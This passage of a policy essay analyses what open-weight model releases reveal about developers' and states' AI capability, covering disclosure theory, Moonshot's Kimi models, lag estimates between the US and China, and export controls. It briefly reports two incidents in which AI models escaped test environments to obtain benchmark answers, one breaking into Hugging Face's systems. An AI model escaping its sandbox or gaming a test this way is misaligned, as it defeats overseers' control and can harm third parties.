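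The rule sets a relative limit. If closed developers release models that are much better at hacking, Moonshot can publish better ones too, and there is no fixed level of ability at which it would have to stop. OpenAI used both a fixed limit and comparisons when it decided to publish gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" risk level that OpenAI had defined in advance. If o3 had been above that level, gpt-oss could not have passed just by being weaker than o3.

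Moonshot's choice of comparison also matters, because a model can be weaker than the best closed models and still increase what criminals can do without supervision. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its filters and may lose the account, while someone who downloads K3.1 Pro faces neither obstacle. The comparison with other open models is therefore more useful here. By Moonshot's count, the cuts put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open, so they may have kept Moonshot from setting a new record among open models on its hacking test.

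Outsiders can't fully check whether Moonshot kept to the rule. Maier points out that the main comparison with closed models comes from an internal benchmark. He also notes that 81% is a high score on real software flaws, even if another model scores higher.

Moonshot also had business reasons to publish a less alarming model, so safety may not have been its only motive. The White House had accused it in July of copying an American model and using banned chips. In August, as Constantin recounts, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the K3.1 Pro launch.

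Whatever the motive, outsiders know about the cuts only because Moonshot announced them. If it had said nothing, rivals would probably have blamed a low score on weak training.

### OpenAI's warning and the case for open models in defence

In August 2026 OpenAI warned repeatedly that open models would soon make cyberattacks much more common. On 16 August its president, Greg Brockman, predicted in a post that the coming release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights would sharply accelerate the threat (Darth Sahara, *OpenAI призналась*, 2026). A week later Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told The Guardian that people would use open models for persistent attacks and that victims would need "really superior models" to defend themselves (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2026). Lehane said open models were only a few months behind closed ones.

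On 27 August the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined more than 100 signatories of an open letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, argues that defenders have a short time to fix old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. OpenAI repeated the argument in October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for giving defenders advanced AI first. In November it launched a model for defenders, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and invited security teams to apply through a trusted-access programme.

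OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice, because it sells the superior models that Lehane says victims will need. The lag estimates support his claim that open models are only months behind, but they don't measure how much damage an open model would cause when it caught up.

The incident that started the debate also involved a closed developer. In July, during a test of hacking ability, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and that the model was trying to steal the test's answers. Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's internal frontier without any release. Brockman later wrote that the incident showed OpenAI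 had underestimated its models' real hacking ability, so even a developer with full access to a model's weights can misjudge what the model can do.

Hugging Face's response became the main example in the case for open models. Perrigo reports that the company says it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help. Closed models often refuse security questions because defenders and attackers are hard to tell apart. Nvidia cited the episode when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of dozens of companies that will build open tools for cyber defence. It argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, especially when they have to act quickly. Willison saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

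Trusted-access programmes meet part of this need. A large bank can apply for one, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may not qualify, and a foreign government may not want an American company to control its defences. Open models don't have these limits, but attackers can use them just as freely.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, tried to judge the balance from events since Zhipu released GLM-5.3. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that this model matched the hacking ability for which Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. A run of critical software flaws followed in October, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also described a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build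 a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, though an attacker would still have to lure people to the site. The October flaws are ambiguous evidence, since a rise in discoveries can mean that defenders are repairing more software, that attackers have more to exploit, or both.

The companies disagree less about banning open models than the public argument suggests. OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter opposing a ban, after it was first published. Anthropic did not, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. He wants governments to test all models above a certain ability level before release, whether open or closed. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied American regulators to restrict open models. Amodei's account and the think tank's could both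 be accurate, because a required test would restrict open models that failed it without banning all open models.

### When silence is bad news

In economics, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers should often assume the worst when a seller could reveal information but chooses not to.

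Suppose sellers have goods with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove its quality at no cost. If none do, buyers will pay for the average, 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. The remaining sellers then average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to prove theirs too. This repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain. Buyers who understand this treat silence as a sign of very low quality.

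Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explains why some sellers stay silent when disclosure is costly. If proof costs 10 in the same example, a seller at 20 keeps 10 after paying for it. If everyone below 20 stays silent, their average quality is also 10, so buyers pay a silent seller 10 and the seller at 20 does equally well either way. Only sellers above 20 disclose, so buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller is the worst.

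Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives another reason, which is that buyers may not know whether the seller has anything to disclose. An informed seller with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for an uninformed one. In the same example, if half the sellers don't know their own quality, informed sellers below about 41 stay silent. The silent group's average quality is also about 41, because it includes many uninformed sellers whose goods are ordinary.

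In all three cases, the sellers with the best products disclose. Two differences can reverse this result for model weights. First, a developer can prove a model's quality more cheaply by selling access to it, so keeping the weights private isn't evidence that the model is weak. Second, publishing a better model's weights gives up more revenue and may enable more serious misuse, whereas Verrecchia assumed that the cost of disclosure was the same for every seller.

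Silence about an internal system is harder to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has anything better than its public models, as in Dye's example, and a company may hide a strong system to avoid alerting rivals or governments. Silence more strongly suggests a weak system when the developer had little to lose by disclosing it. Meta had announced Behemoth, was known for publishing its models and had no large paid model business to protect, so its failure to publish Behemoth is some evidence that the model disappointed. Anthropic has never made a habit of publishing weights, so outsiders could infer almost nothing from the same silence there.

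### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple example shows how a cost that rises with quality removes the strongest models from view. Suppose that a release is worth 30 units to a developer in adoption, recruitment and attention. It also costs the developer 5 units of revenue for each month by which its model leads the best free one. For a lead of L months, the net gain is

30 − 5L.

A developer gains 15 units by publishing with a three-month lead, breaks even at six months, and loses 15 at nine. It therefore publishes only if its lead is six months or less, assuming it publishes when it breaks even.

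Suppose five developers have models that are 2, 4, 6, 13 and 15 months ahead of the best model that was already free to download, and only the three with the smallest leads publish. A rival who downloads all three will find that the best is six months ahead, when the best model in existence is 15 months ahead. The average lead is four months among the published models and eight among all five. Better testing can't correct this error, because the rival can't test the two strongest models.

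The new releases also advance the free frontier by six months, which shortens the other two developers' leads to 7 and 9 months. Both leads are still longer than six months, so these developers continue to withhold their models.

A small change can produce the opposite result. If the fourth developer's lead is 10 months instead of 13, the first releases cut it to four, and that developer publishes too. The free frontier is now 10 months above its old level, so the last developer's lead falls from 15 months to five, and it also publishes. In this example, the strongest model stays unreleased only if it, or a model below it, leads the next-best model by more than six months. Strong competition among open developers can therefore lead the strongest developer to release its weights.

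The free frontier would also rise over time. A model that is 10 months ahead of it today might be only six months ahead in four months, and its developer could then be willing to publish it. By then the developer would probably have a better model, so outsiders would see the old one only when it was no longer the developer's best.

The six-month threshold is the value of a release divided by the revenue lost per month of lead, so the threshold differs between companies. A chip maker that loses only 1 unit per month would publish with a lead of up to 30 months. A company that also expects 20 units of harm from misuse has 10 units of benefit left and would publish with a lead of up to two months.

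This makes a sudden halt in releases difficult to interpret. Suppose an open developer has published a strong model every few months and then publishes nothing for a year. It may have run out of chips or ideas, or it may have made a breakthrough that took it past its threshold for withholding weights. The measured lag of open models would grow in either case, so a rival could conclude that the developer was falling behind when it was actually pulling ahead.

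A developer may publish a model's weights because it has no large lead to protect, in which case the published model is probably close to its best finished model. Or it may publish them because it has something better to sell, in which case the published model may be far below its best, as gpt-oss was. An analyst can often distinguish the two cases by checking what the company charges for. Moonshot sells the same K3.1 Pro that it publishes, apart from any changes it makes before release. Google publishes its Gemma models but sells the stronger Gemini, so Gemma is a poor guide to Google's best.

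### Do leaders close and followers open?

The example implies that developers will withhold models well ahead of the free ones and publish the rest. Björkegren's data broadly fit this prediction. He collected 23 open and 24 closed major releases from late 2022 to 2025. He used ratings from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The open models tended to be further behind the best model available at their release than the closed ones were.

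This pattern does not prove that developers withhold their strongest models. Weaker companies may prefer to release their weights for other reasons, or companies that give their models away may have less money to train the next ones. His sample also leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu, which later published some of the strongest open models.

Comparing models from the same company avoids some of these problems, because the company's skill and resources differ less between them. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but withheld those of GPT-5, and Google similarly publishes Gemma's weights but withholds Gemini's. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. This release is what the example predicts for a model that has lost its lead.

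| Model | Weights | Position when the developer launched or published it | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Open | Near the best closed models | Only if Meta had little revenue to lose |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Open | 130 days behind the closed frontier | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Open | Well below OpenAI's best | Yes |
| Grok 2.5 (2025) | Open | Replaced by newer xAI models | Yes |
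| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Closed | About level with Alibaba's own open model | No |
| Muse Spark (2026) | Closed | Ahead of every open model | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Open | Best open model, near the best closed ones | Yes, on a rough estimate of its lead |
| Qwen4-Max (2026) | Closed | Behind Kimi K3.1 on some tests | No |
| Ergo (2026) | Open | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |

Moonshot AI had less to lose by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro than the model's closeness to the best closed models suggests, partly because it had already given Kimi K3 away. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, which makes the release look like an exception. But the lead that matters in the example is the one over the best free model. On Raschka's index, K3 matched a level that closed models had reached in late April 2026,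 and K3.1 Pro matched one they reached on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was therefore about 130 days ahead of K3 at the pace of closed models. GLM-5.3 was also free by then, so the lead over the best free model may have been smaller.

Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights fits the example in that the model was ahead of its open-weight rivals, but its lead was modest. It scored 3.5 points above the best open-weight model of that spring on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The closed frontier was rising by about a point a month, so that lead amounted to three or four months. Under the example's invented numbers, a lead of that length would have justified a release. Meta must have expected to lose more from a release, or to gain less, than the developer in the example.

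The clearest exceptions are developers that trail the leaders but still withhold their weights. Besides the two Qwen models, an example is Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral kept closed in May 2025 although stronger closed models were on sale. A company can earn money from a weaker model if its customers already use its other services, want a local supplier or need help installing the model. Closed weights are therefore weak evidence that a developer is ahead.

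Outsiders can include only announced models in a comparison like this one. If a developer secretly had a system far ahead of every free model, the prediction would be correct, but the case would be missing from the table.

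## From one developer's release to a state's capability

Moonshot AI's published weights are direct evidence about Moonshot but weaker evidence about China, because Alibaba, ByteDance or a military laboratory might have something better. An assessment of a country's AI has to allow for every developer in it, including those that publish nothing.

### The best system among many

Suppose a country has n developers, and the abilities of their best internal models are D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₙ. The ability of the country's best system is the largest of these:

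S = max(D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ).

A list of a country's AI developers should include closed companies, universities and government laboratories. If three companies' releases score 55, 60 and 65, the country's best system scores at least 65, regardless of the average. A fourth developer that publishes nothing may have a system that would score 80, and further testing of the other three companies' releases would not reveal it.

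A strong release can therefore raise the estimate of a country's best AI, but a weak one can't lower it. If Zhipu's next model disappoints, China still has Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Picking the highest of many scores can also set the floor too high, because the top score is probably partly due to luck. If ten models have the same true ability and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Analysts can avoid most of this error by choosing the best model on one test and then measuring it on another.

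### Producing a model and using one

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any state with enough computers can run it, though few could have trained it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fit in the memory of about twenty large chips, which many governments could buy or rent.

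The release of K3.1 Pro therefore raised the floor on what dozens of states can use, but only for China did it raise the floor on what a state can produce. Analysts often confuse the two when they estimate national capability. A ministry needs to know what a third country can run if it is worried about hackers there, and which states can produce a frontier model if it wants to know who will build the next one.

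A state's capability also depends on how many copies of a model it can run. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), points out that American firms make almost all the chips capable of running Kimi K3. Two states with the same model weights can differ greatly in how many tasks they can give the model at once.

Governments may also decline to use a model they could run. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert add that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron models, and that it is unclear how the order treats models trained this way. So Chinese releases have improved American models, including some that American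 agencies may still be able to buy.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known case of one state adapting another's open weights went in the opposite direction. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which they designed to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions.

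The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that such a small dataset could have achieved much. But Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, and even a small dataset can bring out ability a model already has.

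Other researchers, at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised.

These papers show that Meta's releases raised the level of AI available to the Chinese military. They reveal very little about what China could produce itself, because Meta had done the expensive part of the training. They also do not set an upper limit on China's capability, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing their own models, and a military laboratory with a much better system would have had good reason not to write a paper about it. An analyst who concluded from ChatBIT that China depended on American base models would have had to revise that view when DeepSeek released R1, seven months after the paper appeared.

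### A test on the United States

Judging a state by its open weights can be tested on the United States, because its best public models are closed but their scores are known. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Two days later, Raschka found that Ergo led American open-weight models with a score of 323 on his index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, on 9 June, and the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

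An observer who knew only the American open-weight models would have placed the United States 45 points too low, at a level it had passed about six months earlier. The full error was larger because OpenAI and Anthropic also had unreleased models.

China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score of 337, was 93 days behind the United States. Judged by open weights alone, China would seem to be 177 − 93 = 84 days ahead. The comparison with China is therefore also off by 93 + 84 = 177 days.

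The error also changes for reasons unrelated to American ability. It shrank when Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, because earlier American open-weight models had scored lower. It was much smaller in July 2024, when Meta was publishing its best model. Llama 3.1 405B came out only 71 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 175 days for Ergo. Most of the change since then came from Meta's decision to close its strongest models, so an analyst can't work out one correction from the American case and apply it everywhere.

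An observer asking what AI the United States could use would have made a better estimate. Americans can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as anyone else, so even an observer who did not know about Claude could have put the floor on usable AI in the United States at 337.

### Does the same error apply to China?

Among models the public can use, the error for China is usually much smaller, because more of its leading developers publish the weights of their best ones, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. When Alibaba announced a preview of Qwen3.8 Max in the summer of 2026, NDTV reported that the company planned to publish the weights, which it later did.

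Alibaba's newer flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, but it trails Kimi K3.1 on some tests, so outsiders who study only downloadable models are probably not missing a large jump in general ability. They could still miss strengths in other fields. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes ByteDance's Seedance as one of the most capable video generators in the world, and a comparison of language models would not include it.

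Unreleased Chinese models are harder to account for. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The article also reports that Chinese companies are trying to build their own versions of Anthropic's Mythos. Neither fact shows how good the unreleased models are.

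The state seems more likely to have adapted a company's model with secret data than to have built a secret model far ahead of Moonshot's. To train a frontier model from scratch, a ministry would need thousands of chips and many of the researchers whom the companies also want, while adapting an existing model takes much less, as ChatBIT showed. But this argument relies on how difficult each option would be, and outsiders have no test result to check it against.

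The American error therefore can't simply be added to China's score. A six-month correction would be far too large for public models, and outsiders lack the dates needed to calculate one for internal models.

### Has China caught up?

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this problem into a public dispute. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the United States three or more years ahead of China. By 2025, after DeepSeek-R1, people were estimating the lead in months.

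In his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that even this was out of date. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes his view that the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". His claim was about general ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

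The headlines made stronger claims on narrower evidence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with K3 beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the same ranking "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Luck and specialisation can easily produce a first place on one of many leaderboards.

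Six days after Sacks' comment, UK AISI and CAISI published their contrary result, that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best American models. This refutes the idea that China had caught up in everything, but not Fedasiuk's claim, because a country can be weeks behind in coding and much further behind in hacking.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) traces the claim of a lag of "weeks" to the Artificial Analysis index. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old when K3 launched, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the lag was between 37 and 49 days. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar slant, with 24 on vision or agent work, none on hacking and little serious mathematics.

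Scaling01 then calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. This raised the estimated lag to between 4.4 and 5.3 months. One reason was that K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. The 90% range for K3's score is 153.9 to 158.2. At the top of that range, K3 would match GPT-5.5, which was 84 days old, and the lag estimate would agree with Raschka's.

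| Source | Kind of ability | Estimate after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | General | "A matter of weeks" |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | General, mostly agents and coding | 37 to 49 days |
| Raschka | General | 95 days when the weights came out |
| Lambert | General | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01, using the ECI | General, with hard mathematics | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
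| McGuire | General | 6 to 8 months |
| McGuire | Hacking | About 6 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Hacking | "Significantly below" the frontier |

Lambert's estimate, in Interconnects, was a judgement he made when K3 launched. He thought the gap had been six to nine months until then. McGuire attributed his figure for hacking to the joint assessment, but UK AISI and CAISI gave no figure in months in their written findings.

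General estimates based on a wider mix of tests cluster around three to five months. Describing K3 as "weeks" behind was fair on one popular index, but not in mathematics or hacking.

### How officials and advocates used the numbers

Sacks used the small gap to argue for light regulation, since a country about to lose its lead shouldn't slow its companies down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 to argue nearly the opposite, that America dominated the race, and to say that relying on foreign AI was foolish. McGuire believes China is keeping pace by using American chips and copied data, and wants to cut off both.

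In August, Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. He cited the K3 assessment and wanted more testing of how Chinese models manipulate content. Each of these people could support a policy with a credible figure, partly because their figures measured different abilities.

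Independent writers have interests as well. Jack Clark, who co-founded Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of broader ability. Fedasiuk is harder to fit into a camp. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he calls for sanctions on Chinese laboratories that copy American models by fraud, but he also argues that copying explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe.

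The disagreement continued into the autumn. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap doesn't imply a small delay, because a few points near the top of a test may take months to gain. In late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

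### Looking back and looking forward

All the estimates in the table concern the past, but scaling01 also forecast how long a Chinese developer would need to reach the current American level. Based on the trend in Moonshot's scores, scaling01 expected the company to match Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI around 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced the model.

Later releases allow a rough check of scaling01's prediction. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 came out and 211 days after Mythos Preview. China therefore caught up with the summer's American frontier a little sooner than predicted. The comparison is inexact because it uses a different index and Mythos Preview may be stronger than Fable 5. The American frontier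 had also advanced by November.

According to scaling01, Mythos Preview's system card shows that Anthropic employees could use the model from 24 February 2026, 142 days before K3 launched. By scaling01's estimate, it scored 161 on the ECI, well above K3. Unless Anthropic improved the model a great deal before announcing it in April, the United States already had a better system than K3 in February. The two countries would therefore not have been level even if K3 had matched the best public American model.

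### What several strong developers add

When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI still considered the release significant as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the domestic and open-weight frontiers.

Depth can be measured by removing the leading developer and seeing how far the country's best score falls. The table applies this method to CAISI's results, in percent. All the runners-up are DeepSeek models because CAISI's comparison included no other Chinese company.

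| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese score without Moonshot | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

Without Moonshot, China's score would have been 1.4 points lower in software, unchanged on Cybench and 14 points lower on CVE-Bench. A single strong release can't show how much a state depends on one developer. DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 that at least one Chinese company could build a strong model, but that success might have depended on a few exceptional people or a lucky choice of method. Luck becomes a less convincing explanation when a second company with different staff reaches a similar level.

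Since then, the lead among Chinese developers has changed repeatedly. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. In October, Brand and Lambert found that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, topped Artificial Analysis' open-model ranking, days before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Gul also cites LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June and, by Gul's account, trained entirely on Chinese chips. If so, the model is evidence about China's hardware as well as about Meituan.

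Many developers also give a country more chances at a breakthrough. Suppose each of five companies has a 30% chance of reaching some new level within six months. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

An analyst who followed only the current leader would have put it at 30%. But the companies' chances aren't independent, because the companies read the same papers and many need the same American chips. If a chip shortage stopped all of them at once, having five companies would be little better than having one. Gul argues that China's AI has no single point of failure. That is true of its companies, but its chip supply may be one.

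Having many developers also divides a country's chips and researchers into smaller shares. A government that forced developers to pool their resources might produce a better model than any of them has now, so the best existing model can understate what a state could build in an emergency.

Popularity is a poor guide to which developers matter. K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, but in its first month it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had in its first month. Gul's evidence for Xiaomi and Meituan includes their share of OpenRouter traffic, which partly reflects price.

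### China's proposed export controls

Governments can change which models outsiders see. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need approval before deploying a model with restricted technology overseas. AsiaOne reports that the controls would not apply to access through websites, apps or paid interfaces, or to technology already in the public domain.

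Under the proposal, open-source releases would get simplified licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, describes this licensing as automatic and reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October. Brand and Lambert considered the alarm about the proposal overblown because of the simplified licensing. They also reported a view that the proposal's main purpose may be to prevent foreign takeovers of Chinese start-ups, but noted that many specialists see it as a framework that Beijing could tighten later.

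Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments, so the proposal did not stop that release. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights on 16 November, the day after the comment period ended. The timing does not prove that the proposal led Alibaba to withhold them, since it had kept most of its earlier Max models closed for its own reasons.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that a stricter category in the draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Foreign testers could then not lawfully obtain the systems most relevant to China's military strength. The proposed ban suggests that Beijing expects such systems to matter, but it doesn't show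 how good they are.

If approval remains automatic, Chinese releases will be about as informative as before. If officials begin refusing some of them, outsiders will see only the models Beijing is willing to share, and will no longer be able to tell a weak developer from one that was denied a licence.

### American controls on closed models

The United States has already restricted closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

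While the models were off, a foreign agency that tested whatever it could buy would have judged the United States weaker than a few weeks earlier, even though American ability had not fallen. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving only Americans, the best public model would have depended on the tester's nationality.

When officials delay the release of an American model, the measured lag also shrinks by a day for each day of delay. The Washington Post reported that officials' concerns about hackers had delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks. Fedasiuk's "weeks" refers to a lag of only 37 to 49 days, so such delays could account for much of the apparent catching up on that index.

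Governments also decide which test results to publish. Khanna complained in the letter that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on content manipulation by Chinese models, which its earlier evaluations had included.
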